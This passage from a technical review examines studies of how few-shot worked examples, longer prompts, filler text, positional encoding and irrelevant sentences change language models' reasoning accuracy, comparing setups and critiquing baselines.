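The examples appear in both factors, so they can lead the model to a worse chain of thought or to a wrong answer after a good one.

To separate the two, Wang and colleagues let the model think with an example in the prompt, then removed the example and had the model answer from the question and its thinking. The model did better than when the example stayed in place, but worse than with no example at all, so the example must have hurt performance partly during the thinking phase.

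They read failed outputs and found two patterns. In one, which they call semantic misleading, the model treats a similar-looking problem as the same problem and copies steps from it. Their main case is a question about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example also used the digits 1 to 8, but asked for two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model then concluded that the digits in odd and even positions of the new number must each add up to 18.

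Wang and colleagues count this as a misapplied shortcut, but the conclusion is true. The eight digits add up to 36. For a number divisible by 11, the difference between the two sums must be a multiple of 11, and here it must also be even, so it is 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four different digits that add up to 7, and the smallest possible total is 10. The model may well have copied the step instead of deriving it, but this step can't have made its answer wrong.

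A chemistry case is more convincing. The example ranked compounds by how fast they react, using one simple rule. The new question also asked for compounds in order, this time substituted benzene rings. The model again used one simple rule, that every group which makes the ring less reactive directs new groups to the same position, and ignored halogens, a well-known exception.

In the other pattern, the model fails to apply the example's method to the new question. In a physics example, the solution found how long a particle lives at rest, lengthened that time to account for the particle's speed, and then computed how far it travels. The new question needed the same three steps, but the model skipped the second, so its distance was too short. Another task was to choose chairs from a row of 16 so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides. The example showed how to turn a seating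 rule into an explicit list of forbidden patterns. The model didn't make such a list, and ruled out any two neighbouring chairs instead of any three in a row.

These cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. Failure to transfer a method also can't explain a drop in accuracy by itself, because a model that gets nothing from an example should do as well as it does without one. For accuracy to fall, the example has to displace something the model would otherwise have done, as it does when the model copies from it.

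*Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) provides separate evidence that solutions in the prompt can sway a strong reasoning model. It reports a test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on two AIME 2025 problems that the model only occasionally solved. Each prompt contained one correct solution to the problem and between 0 and 12 wrong ones, in random order. Accuracy fell as the number of wrong solutions rose. Unlike the usual few-shot examples, these solutions addressed the same problem the model had to solve. But if a model mistakes a similar problem for the one it has to solve, a correct solution to the similar problem has much the same effect as a wrong solution to the actual problem.

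### Extracting insights and then solving without the examples

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Insight-to-Solve, keeps the example's solution away from the model while it works on the new problem:

1. The model compares the example question with the new question and lists similarities and differences, without solving anything.
2. It reads the example's solution alongside this comparison and writes down the ideas that might carry over.
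3. It solves the new question with the help of those notes, but without the example's chain of thought.

A longer version adds as many as three rounds of revision. In each round, the model suggests corrections to its reasoning, checks them and applies the best one. It then writes the answer using only the question and the revised reasoning.

Both versions beat direct use of the question on AIME 2025. The table also shows majority votes over 3 and 32 attempts without examples:

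| Model | No examples | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 51.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 44.7% |

The method clearly stops examples from doing harm, but it is less clear whether they help, because the procedure also uses more computation. Wang and colleagues compare the short version with a vote of three, since the model processes the new question three times in each. The short version scored 1.3 to 2.7 points higher, a difference of less than one problem. They compare the longer version with a vote of 32. On AIME, the vote did slightly better for all three models, while on GPQA Diamond the longer version did better for two of the three.

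Other methods that use no examples also did well. When the 14-billion-parameter model criticised and rewrote its own solution, it scored 56.7% on AIME, compared with 54.0% for the short version. A fairer test of the examples would run the same three steps with an unrelated example, or with notes the model wrote from the question alone.

GPT-4.1 gained the most, rising from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME, but it has no thinking phase. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points, which is again less than one problem.

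### Gains from a very low baseline

A few months earlier, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested seven reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, five of them distilled from R1, on six mathematics tests, from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. They gave each model the question alone, with "Let's think step by step", or after five worked examples. They report that accuracy rose in 72% of cases.

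That figure combines the effects of the instruction and the examples. The examples alone raised accuracy in 33 of 42 comparisons, and some of the gains were large. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, for instance, went from 10.0% on AIME 2024 with no examples to 56.7% with one.

But 10.0% is a strange score for this model. DeepSeek's own figure is 72.6%, also without examples. The other distilled models show the same gap:

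| Model distilled from R1 | No examples, Ge and colleagues | One example | Five examples | No examples, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 55.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 6.7% | 36.7% | 33.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 10.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 72.6% |
| Llama 8B | 36.7% | not tested | 23.3% | 50.4% |

Ge and colleagues' scores with examples are all below DeepSeek's scores without them. Results from other testers suggest that DeepSeek's figures aren't inflated by much. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*, a page of test results, lists 56% for the largest model on a mock AIME. 360ZhiNao's *Light-R1-32B-DS*, the page for a rival model, lists 54.9% for the same DeepSeek model on AIME 2025. These exams differ from AIME 2024, but a model that solves more than half of either should solve more than three problems in 30.

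### What was wrong with the set-up

Ge and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. DeepSeek had found that with long chains of thought, greedy decoding makes a model repeat itself more and makes results less stable. DeepSeek ran its own tests at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token, and zero means greedy decoding. On the model's download page, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition.

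The outputs on AIME look as if this happened. Without examples, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let me verify" an average of 414 times per problem, and the smallest model 838 times. With five examples, the 32-billion-parameter model's average dropped to 2.6. Ge and colleagues call this overthinking, and they found that another distilled model gives unusual weight to such words in its attention layers. But one would also expect hundreds of such phrases per problem from text stuck in a loop.

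One printed output illustrates the behaviour. The model reached the correct answer, 55, about halfway through. It then suggested 2024 instead, recalculated, returned to 55 and checked several more times before stopping. It used 1,088 thinking tokens without examples in the prompt, compared with 420 with them. The model answered correctly both times, so this output shows only a mild form of the behaviour.

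Too little thinking was also a problem. On MATH, many outputs to the bare question contained fewer than 30 thinking tokens. The prompt for the Qwen-based models was just "Question:", the problem and "Answer:", which encourages an immediate reply. Early R1 models could skip the thinking phase unless the software started it. According to NVIDIA's page for a later version, R1-0528, users no longer need to begin the output with the marker that forces the model to think.

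Worked examples would correct both faults by showing the model that steps come before the answer and where to stop. With five examples in the prompt, correct outputs on MATH clustered around 100 thinking tokens, a tiny fraction of what R1 normally uses on competition problems. The models seem to have copied the examples' short style, which worked better than looping or answering immediately but worse than ordinary thinking.

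The Llama-based model is the most informative exception. Its prompt used "User:" and "Assistant:", which is closer to a normal chat, and it scored 36.7% on AIME without examples, by far the best baseline in the study. With five examples, its AIME score fell to 23.3%. Its scores also fell on three of the other five tests, including GSM8K, where it dropped from 78.2% to 69.1%. This model differs from the others in more than its prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the prompt's effect. But it was the only distilled model with a reasonable AIME score before examples were added, and the only one whose AIME score fell afterward.

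On most of the other tests, much of the improvement didn't require examples. The instruction "Let's think step by step" raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 42.3% to 75.6%, compared with 79.0% with five examples. On GSM8K, the model scored higher with the instruction (92.0%) than with the examples (83.2%). The examples helped much more than the instruction on two tests. On AIME, the instruction raised the score to just 13.3%. On a set of SAT questions, the examples raised the score from 81.2% to 100%, while the instruction made no difference.

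The gains that Ge and colleagues found are therefore real for their set-up, but they mostly reflect examples compensating for a poor prompt and poor decoding settings. The examples may also have improved the reasoning, which a rerun at DeepSeek's recommended settings would test.

The claim that one example works best is weaker still. With one to five examples, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 17, 12, 9, 13 and 13 of the 30 AIME problems, respectively. The test is so short, and the scores so uneven, that they are weak evidence of the ideal number. The advantage of one example could also depend on which example it was.

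### A simple game with strange rules

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with a clear baseline. Each prompt describes a soccer shootout with five shots per team and asks who won. The ordinary rules award a point for each hit. Variants award a point for each miss, give the win to the lowest score, award ice cream or cars instead of points, or have the players shoot a net at a ball. All versions require only simple counting.

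Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, answered every zero-shot question correctly, 100 for each of seven sets of rules. With three solved examples under the same rules, both made mistakes:

| Rules | R1-0528 | Nemotron Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 100% |
| Misses score | 88% | 94% |
| Lowest score wins | 92% | 97% |
| Ice cream instead of points | 91% | 99% |
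| Cars instead of points | 96% | 99% |
| Net and ball swapped | 91% | 95% |
| Misses score, and net and ball swapped | 89% | 95% |

R1-0528 scored 100% without examples, so this test could not have shown a benefit from adding them. It did show a clear loss, since the model made 55 mistakes in 700 questions with examples.

The few-shot test used questions that the models as a group had done worse on in the zero-shot test. This makes the comparison unfair to weaker models, but it can't easily explain why two models with no zero-shot mistakes made errors in the few-shot test.

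Albright and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest that the models were unfamiliar with prompts that introduce each question and answer with "Q:" and "A:". The examples might also have interfered with the counting. Each one describes another match in the same kinds of sentences, so a model could mix up the shots of two matches or carry over a result. Checking which shots the model counted in its wrong answers would test this.

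The harm extended to models without a thinking phase, which lost more than the reasoning models did. Averaged over the seven sets of rules, the two reasoning models lost about 5 points, the five cheaper models without a thinking phase lost about 7, and the seven more expensive ones lost about 19. An explanation that applies only to reasoning models would therefore not account for most of this effect.

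### Evidence from 2026 models

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The newest models already score close to the maximum on the same tests, so examples can now improve results only on harder problems or by supplying missing information.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports gains on a task of the latter kind. Models had to track positions on a graph whose points had fruit names and name the fruit two steps to the right. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 examples, and stronger models generally gained substantially. But the tests suppressed reasoning. GPT-6.1-Terra ran with its reasoning effort set to "none", and no reply could exceed 16 tokens. The result shows that current models can still learn from examples when they answer immediately, but the tests did not cover what happens when they reason first.

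*LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026) tested a model on harder work, nine physics problems that it attempted with the help of Maple, a program for symbolic mathematics. The model solved five problems with ten worked examples, and a different set of five with three examples that covered a broad range. Three examples tailored to the problems gave the most correct solutions and, on average, needed the fewest exchanges with Maple. The researchers chose the tailored examples after seeing where the model had failed, which gave those examples an advantage. All three prompts contained examples, so the results don't show whether using examples is better than using none. Chung and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 have the same limit because they include no zero-shot score.

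A correct example can also hurt recent models for reasons other than length or similarity. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested instruction-tuned models from several generations, up to Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They measure how useful an example i is by removing it from the set D:

usefulness of i = R(D without i) − R(D)

Here R is the expected error rate, so the value is positive if the example reduces errors and negative if it adds to them. This definition does not depend on whether the example is correct. Changing the questions in the examples while keeping every answer right could lower accuracy substantially, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

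### Why the results conflict

The four main studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Wang and colleagues | Ge and colleagues | Albright and colleagues | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of examples | Lower accuracy | Usually higher accuracy | Lower accuracy | Accuracy often rises as examples are added |
| Source of the solutions | R1 | Short written solutions | Correct answers to earlier test questions | Mostly the datasets' own solutions |
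| Length | About 6,100 tokens of thinking each on AIME | A few sentences to a paragraph | A match commentary and an answer | Up to 131,000 tokens for a whole prompt |
| Choice | Most similar questions | A set for each test | Random, under the same rules | Mostly not chosen by similarity |
| Number | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 16 to 128 |
| Difficulty of the test | High | Low to high | Very low | Medium |
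| Score without examples | Close to published scores | Far below published scores | 100% | Not reported |

Different baselines are the most likely reason Ge and colleagues disagree with Wang and colleagues. Both tested R1-distilled models on AIME, but only Ge and colleagues started from scores far below what the models normally achieve. The fall in the Llama-based model's score fits this explanation, but none of the four studies tests it directly by giving the same models the same examples under both set-ups.

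The missing baseline also makes the many-shot gains easier to reconcile with the losses. Wang and colleagues stopped at three examples and Chung and colleagues started at 16, so both results would hold if accuracy falls with the first few examples and recovers as more are added. Alternatively, only long solutions may do harm. A single test with 0, 1, 3, 16 and 128 examples of moderate length would distinguish these possibilities.

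Chung and colleagues tested similarity more directly and found that the most similar examples did worst on reasoning problems. This supports the idea of semantic misleading, although they used different models and many more examples. The soccer questions are also consistent with this idea, since they are almost identical apart from the shots and the names. But similarity probably isn't the only cause of harm, because DeepSeek's warning also covers standard test prompts, which usually show the same few examples with every question.

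The effects of the solutions' length and source are harder to separate. Wang and colleagues' examples were long and came from R1, while those of Ge and colleagues were short. Long examples take up space that the model may need for thinking. Short ones can make its thinking too brief, an effect that *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes in base models on hard problems. Chung and colleagues often got better results with a model's own solutions, but Wang and colleagues' distilled models lost accuracy even with solutions in the style they had learned from. To measure the effect of length alone, a study would have to shorten the same solutions in stages and leave the model equal room to think each time.

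## Why prompt length alone lowers accuracy

Every worked example makes the prompt longer. In a long prompt, a model can get a question wrong that it answers correctly in a short one, even when it can repeat the relevant facts word for word. Common tests of long prompts don't detect this problem because they only check whether the model can retrieve a sentence hidden in a long document.

### The same task in a longer prompt

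Earlier comparisons often used different tasks for short and long prompts, so a lower score could mean that the longer task was harder. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) kept the task fixed and changed only the text around it. Each of its 300 true-or-false questions depends on two facts. In one, the model is told that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and has to say whether Samantha is younger than Julian. Levy and colleagues expanded each fact into a paragraph and added irrelevant text until the prompt reached about 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 tokens.

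Average accuracy across five models dropped from 92% to 68% when prompts reached 3,000 tokens, far below the models' limits. Guessing would score 50%, since half the correct answers are "true", so the models lost more than half of their lead over guessing. Some of the loss came from models replying that the text didn't contain enough information. These replies counted as wrong and became more common as prompts grew.

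Levy and colleagues also padded prompts with copies of the two key paragraphs, so that models would not have to search for them. Accuracy still fell as prompts grew longer, though for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant text. Irrelevant passages from books lowered most models' accuracy more than irrelevant paragraphs from the same task, even though the task paragraphs look more like the key ones.

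For most models, asking for written steps raised accuracy by about the same amount at every prompt length, so accuracy still fell as prompts got longer. GPT-4 was the exception and gained more from the steps in longer prompts. In long prompts, models more often gave the answer before the steps or left a needed fact out of them. The odds of a wrong answer were about 3.6 times as high when the answer came first and 3.1 times as high when a fact was missing. The missing facts suggest that the models sometimes overlooked the evidence, which would make the decline partly a retrieval problem.

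### Exact recall with lower accuracy

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule that out. They split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and inserted filler between them. They used four tasks:

- GSM8K, where the evidence is the problem's description together with some reasoning steps.
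- MMLU, where the evidence is the description, and the question comes with its four options.
- HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the evidence is the definition of the function to write.
- Variable sums, where the evidence gives the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three.

In a separate run, the model had to copy out the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same number as without filler. But its accuracy in answering these problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. The model was told to answer with only the number of the correct option, so a shorter written chain of thought can't explain this loss.

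Recall didn't stay this high in every test. Mistral 7B's recall of MMLU problems fell by 28.9 percentage points at 30,000 tokens, which nearly fills its 32,000-token window. On HumanEval, however, its exact recall rose from 81.5% to 91.0% while its accuracy fell from 34.8% to zero.

Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. First they replaced the essays with whitespace. Next they masked the filler, which means that they blocked attention to it but left the evidence and the question in the same positions as before. The model could then see only what it would see in a short prompt. These are Llama's results with 30,000 tokens of filler:

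| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays, change in points | Whitespace | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 |
| MMLU | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 |
| HumanEval | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 |

Llama did worse on GSM8K with masked filler than with unmasked essays. This suggests that distraction isn't the main cause of the loss, since masking should then have removed most of it. Each figure comes from a single run, but losses of this size across four tasks are unlikely to be due to chance.

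The filler also separates the evidence from the question, so Du and colleagues ran another test with all the whitespace first and the evidence right next to the question. Llama still lost 7.1 points on GSM8K, 18.3 on HumanEval, 19.4 on MMLU and 20.0 on variable sums. The losses on variable sums and HumanEval were much smaller than when whitespace separated the evidence from the question, but those on GSM8K and MMLU were about the same. This layout is the closest to a few-shot prompt, where the whole question follows the examples.

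Closed models generally lost less accuracy. Du and colleagues tested them only with whitespace between the evidence and the question, and didn't measure their recall. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and at most 3.1 on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K and lost at most 3.9 on the other tasks.

The figures for Claude are less reliable. Its results for variable sums and HumanEval are identical at every length, which is probably a copying error. Du and colleagues also call the model Claude 3.5 in their table but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text. Its reported MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of its outputs probably had no answer in the expected format. That would be a failure to follow the instructions or an error in answer extraction, and would be weak evidence about the model's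 reasoning.

### Reciting the evidence in a fresh prompt

If a model can copy the evidence but can't use it well in a long prompt, it may do better in a new, short one. Du and colleagues tested this in two steps:

1. The model reads the long prompt and copies out the relevant parts.
2. It solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the copied text and the question.

Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K, with essays as filler, improved at every length:

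| Tokens of filler | Ordinary prompt | Recite, then solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

The method added 5.6 points even when there was no filler to remove, so part of the benefit comes from something other than a shorter prompt. But it added 31.2 points with 26,250 tokens of filler, and most of that gain must come from removing the filler.

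GPT-4o gained less from reciting on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a standard test of long prompts. Its largest improvement was from 68.4% to 72.4%, with prompts of 32,000 tokens. On the easier task at 128,000 tokens, it scored 88.2% with or without reciting. Reciting also removes misleading documents from these prompts, so the gains don't isolate the effect of length.

The method only works if the model copies the right text. Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER test because those models' retrieval errors lowered accuracy below that of the ordinary prompt. *RecaLLM* (2026) trains models to pause during their reasoning and quote from the prompt, with software ensuring that the quotation is exact. The models trained on prompts of 10,000 tokens and still showed gains at up to 128,000.

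*RecaLLM* also exposes a weakness in the argument from perfect recall. Models had to look up a value in a long prompt, either immediately or after solving a maths problem that determined which value to find. They did much worse after the maths problem, even though they usually solved it correctly. They often made up the value even when given the right key and the words just before the value. Du and colleagues measured recall only at the start of the output, so a model that can recite the evidence there may still fail to retrieve it in the middle of a solution.

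A model's own reasoning also lengthens its context. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) applies a similar remedy, replacing each stretch of reasoning with a summary from which the model continues.

### Attention spread over more tokens

One candidate cause is that attention weights sum to one, so every additional token takes a share. Suppose that one important token scores 8 higher than each of n others. After softmax, its weight is

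e⁸ / (e⁸ + n)

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the weight shrinks quickly as n grows:

| Other tokens (n) | Weight of the important token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 30,000 | 9% |

A model could compensate by giving the important token a higher score. To keep its weight at 75% among 30,000 others, its lead over their scores would have to grow from 8 to about 11.4. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the length. But a transformer's scores have an upper limit, so its attention must spread out once the input is long enough, as *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves. The proof doesn't establish whether this happens at 30,000 tokens or at 30 million.

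Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this dilution in a small model (0.6 billion parameters) they trained to pick the document that answers a query. As the collection grew, the right document's share of one attention layer's output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual parts of the attention mechanism still ranked that document first more often than the model picked it, so the model had partly located the answer, but the signal was too weak to determine its output.

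To counteract the dilution, they then multiplied the attention scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, which widens the gaps between scores as the collection grows, and let some layers attend to only a few documents. On one test with about a million tokens in the prompt, the share of queries the model got right rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. This improvement is stronger evidence than a correlation, although it concerns retrieval in a model trained on much smaller collections.

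The worked example assumes that every filler token scores only 8 below the important one. If filler scores 14 below it, the important token still gets 98% of the attention weight with 30,000 filler tokens, so the share of attention a long text takes up depends on its content as well as its length.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested the effect of prompt length on five small open models. The prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, such as random words or a repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time. When the filler was similar sentences about secret codes, the model's accuracy at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens was 11% to 21%.

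That comparison may overstate the harm from competition, because some of the filler sentences gave the river a different code and nothing in the prompt identified the correct one. At 32,000 tokens, there were about 50 of these contradictory sentences. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without such contradictions, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, so a similar format did little harm by itself.

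Liu also measured how much attention the correct sentence received. This explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of prompt length explained at most 8%. Attention therefore predicts failure, but it may not cause it, because Liu didn't intervene on attention.

### Distances between tokens

When the filler is masked, the model attends to exactly the same tokens as in the short prompt, so dilution can't explain the losses. The only difference is that those tokens are farther apart.

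The attention formula alone takes no account of word order, so a model needs some way to encode positions. Most open models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between two tokens at a distance of m is then

S(m) = Σₙ aₙ cos(m ωₙ + φₙ)

The sum runs over the pairs, ωₙ is the rotation speed of pair n, and aₙ and φₙ depend on the content of the two tokens. In a typical set-up with Llama 3's settings, the fastest pair makes more than 5,200 full turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

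The same two tokens can therefore get a high score at one distance and a low score at another. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives an example in which, for the query "country", "France" scores higher than "chair" when both are nearby, but the order can reverse at some greater distance. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the chance of such a reversal approaches 50% as the context grows. Slower rotations make reversals rarer but make neighbouring positions harder to tell apart.

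Across 49 task settings, Wu and colleagues estimated that reasoning tasks were more exposed to reversals, while tasks that retrieve several items were more exposed to problems with neighbouring positions. This could help explain why a model can still copy text that it no longer reasons about correctly.

Adjusting the fast rotations raised accuracy by up to 20 points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama 3.1 8B. But Wu and colleagues tried several adjustments on the same questions and reported the best one, which exaggerates the gains. Even so, about a third of the settings didn't improve.

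Training may make long distances harder still, because training texts contain few of them. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 2,047 pairs of tokens are one position apart, but only one pair is 2,047 apart. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5% of the total in a training collection cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens.

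An and colleagues trained two models of 1.3 billion parameters, one on texts of up to 2,048 tokens and the other on texts of up to 4,096. The two models could retrieve numbers from prompts of about the same length once they had seen the corresponding distances between tokens about equally often. In another experiment, they replaced rare long distances with common shorter ones when running seven open models. Without any retraining, the models' scores on a retrieval test rose by 18 points on average.

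Rare distances don't explain all of Du and colleagues' results, however. Llama lost 11.3 points on MMLU with only 3,750 masked tokens, but in An and colleagues' tests, the same model's retrieval got markedly worse only at distances of more than 90,000 tokens. Masking must therefore also lower accuracy in some other way.

### Whether masked text and whitespace are neutral

In ordinary text, a token can always draw on the tokens just before it. Masking leaves an empty gap of thousands of positions, which Liu argues never occurs in training. To isolate the gap's effect, Liu compared the same neutral filler with and without masking, and found that masking lowered accuracy more than the filler itself did. With 32,000 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved the code 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible and 48% to 54% of the time when it was masked.

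Liu also reproduced the loss on MMLU, where 30,000 masked tokens lowered the accuracy of two other models by 11 to 18 points. The effect Du and colleagues found is real, but this evidence suggests that it is partly due to the unnatural gap left by the masked tokens.

Whitespace can be harmful too. Qwen2.5-1.5B had these MMLU scores with different kinds of filler:

| Filler, up to 4,096 tokens | Accuracy |
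|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Whitespace | 36.0% |

Thousands of blank tokens in a row are rare in ordinary documents, so a model may handle them badly for reasons that have little to do with length. This makes two of Du and colleagues' three versions weaker tests of length alone. The essays, and the book passages that Levy and colleagues used, are more natural but can distract the model.

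The evidence that long prompts can hurt reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence that length alone does. Liu's results also don't settle whether length alone is responsible, because they come mostly from a simple retrieval task, and Liu didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. The missing experiment would add 30,000 tokens of ordinary, neutral text to multi-step problems.

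### When a longer prompt helps

Repeating a prompt can raise accuracy even though it makes the prompt longer. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, a Google study, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) included the whole prompt twice and told the models not to reason. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, on GSM8K, MATH and other tests. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly lowered it in none. Their threshold for significance was loose, but chance alone would have produced only three or four significant gains and about as many significant losses.

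Repeating the prompt helps because a token can draw only on the tokens before it. If the answer options come before the question, the model first processes them without access to the question. In the second copy, every token can draw on the complete first copy. Consistent with this explanation, gains on multiple-choice tests were larger when the options came first. The largest reported gain was in finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not improve accuracy.

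When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, repeating the prompt raised accuracy in five comparisons, lowered it in one and made no significant difference in 22. Reasoning often begins by restating the question, which already gives the model a second copy. Repeating only part of the prompt may not be enough to improve accuracy. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating just the question neither raised nor lowered accuracy on three reading tests.

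Leviathan and colleagues got these gains by adding one or two copies of the full prompt. Levy and colleagues, who found that copies of the key paragraphs lowered accuracy, used about a dozen copies to reach 3,000 tokens. The two results may be compatible, because a second copy gives the model another chance to connect the parts of the prompt, while later ones may add little except length.

### Results from newer models

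Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested several recent Chinese models with a set-up close to many-shot prompting. They filled the prompt with other GSM8K problems and their worked solutions, then put the test question at the end. Accuracy stayed high even at 64,000 tokens:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
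| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (older) | 90% | 86% | 94% |

Each score comes from 50 questions, so a two-point difference is a single question. Some models did far worse when the question was in the middle of the filler, but few-shot prompts put the question last. When an easy problem comes last, tens of thousands of tokens of worked examples seem to do little harm to these models' accuracy. The scores are too close to 100% to show whether the examples helped.

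Even Qwen2.5-7B did well, so the models' newness isn't the only reason for the good results. Zhang and colleagues kept each question in one piece, whereas Du and colleagues usually separated the facts from the question. Zhang and colleagues also used GSM8K, the benchmark on which Llama lost the least accuracy in Du and colleagues' tests. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu tested a leading closed model with the facts and question separated, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy today's best models would lose in that setup.

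Longer prompts still lower accuracy on tasks that chain facts together. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on three tasks at up to about 28,000 tokens, with 30 trials at each length. The model always retrieved a fact from a fixed position, and it still scored 90% on finding the most common words at the longest length. But its accuracy at following a variable through six steps fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

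Longer prompts often contain harder problems, which can make length look more harmful than it is. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) first used prompts that contained only the facts needed for each proof, so deeper proofs came with longer prompts. A statistical analysis attributed nearly all the errors to prompt length. The researchers then asked questions of different depths about the same set of facts, so that depth no longer rose with prompt length. In this second test, length and depth lowered accuracy by comparable amounts.

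GSM8K may also show so little harm because its problems are relatively easy. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models reason less when long text is added to the prompt, and that among olympiad-style problems, this lowers accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones.

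## Irrelevant text and the position of key information

Accuracy depends on the content of the added text as well as its length. A single irrelevant sentence can lower accuracy sharply if it looks like part of the question. The position of useful facts also matters, because a model may use a fact at the start or end of a prompt but not the same fact in the middle.

### One irrelevant sentence in a maths problem

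In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 and last two months each, and the model must calculate how much she will spend in a year. In the added sentence, her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. The model correctly answered $48 without this sentence, but multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96 when it was included. That calculation does not use the irrelevant 10, so the added sentence caused an error without supplying a wrong number.

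Shi and colleagues varied the topic, names and numbers in the added sentences and tested 4,000 of the resulting problems on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family:

| Prompt | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 95.0% | 72.4% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 44.0% | 29.0% |
| One worked example, majority vote of 20 chains | 96.0% | 88.1% |

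With one worked example and no voting, the model solved only 6 of the 100 problems correctly with every sentence it was tested on.

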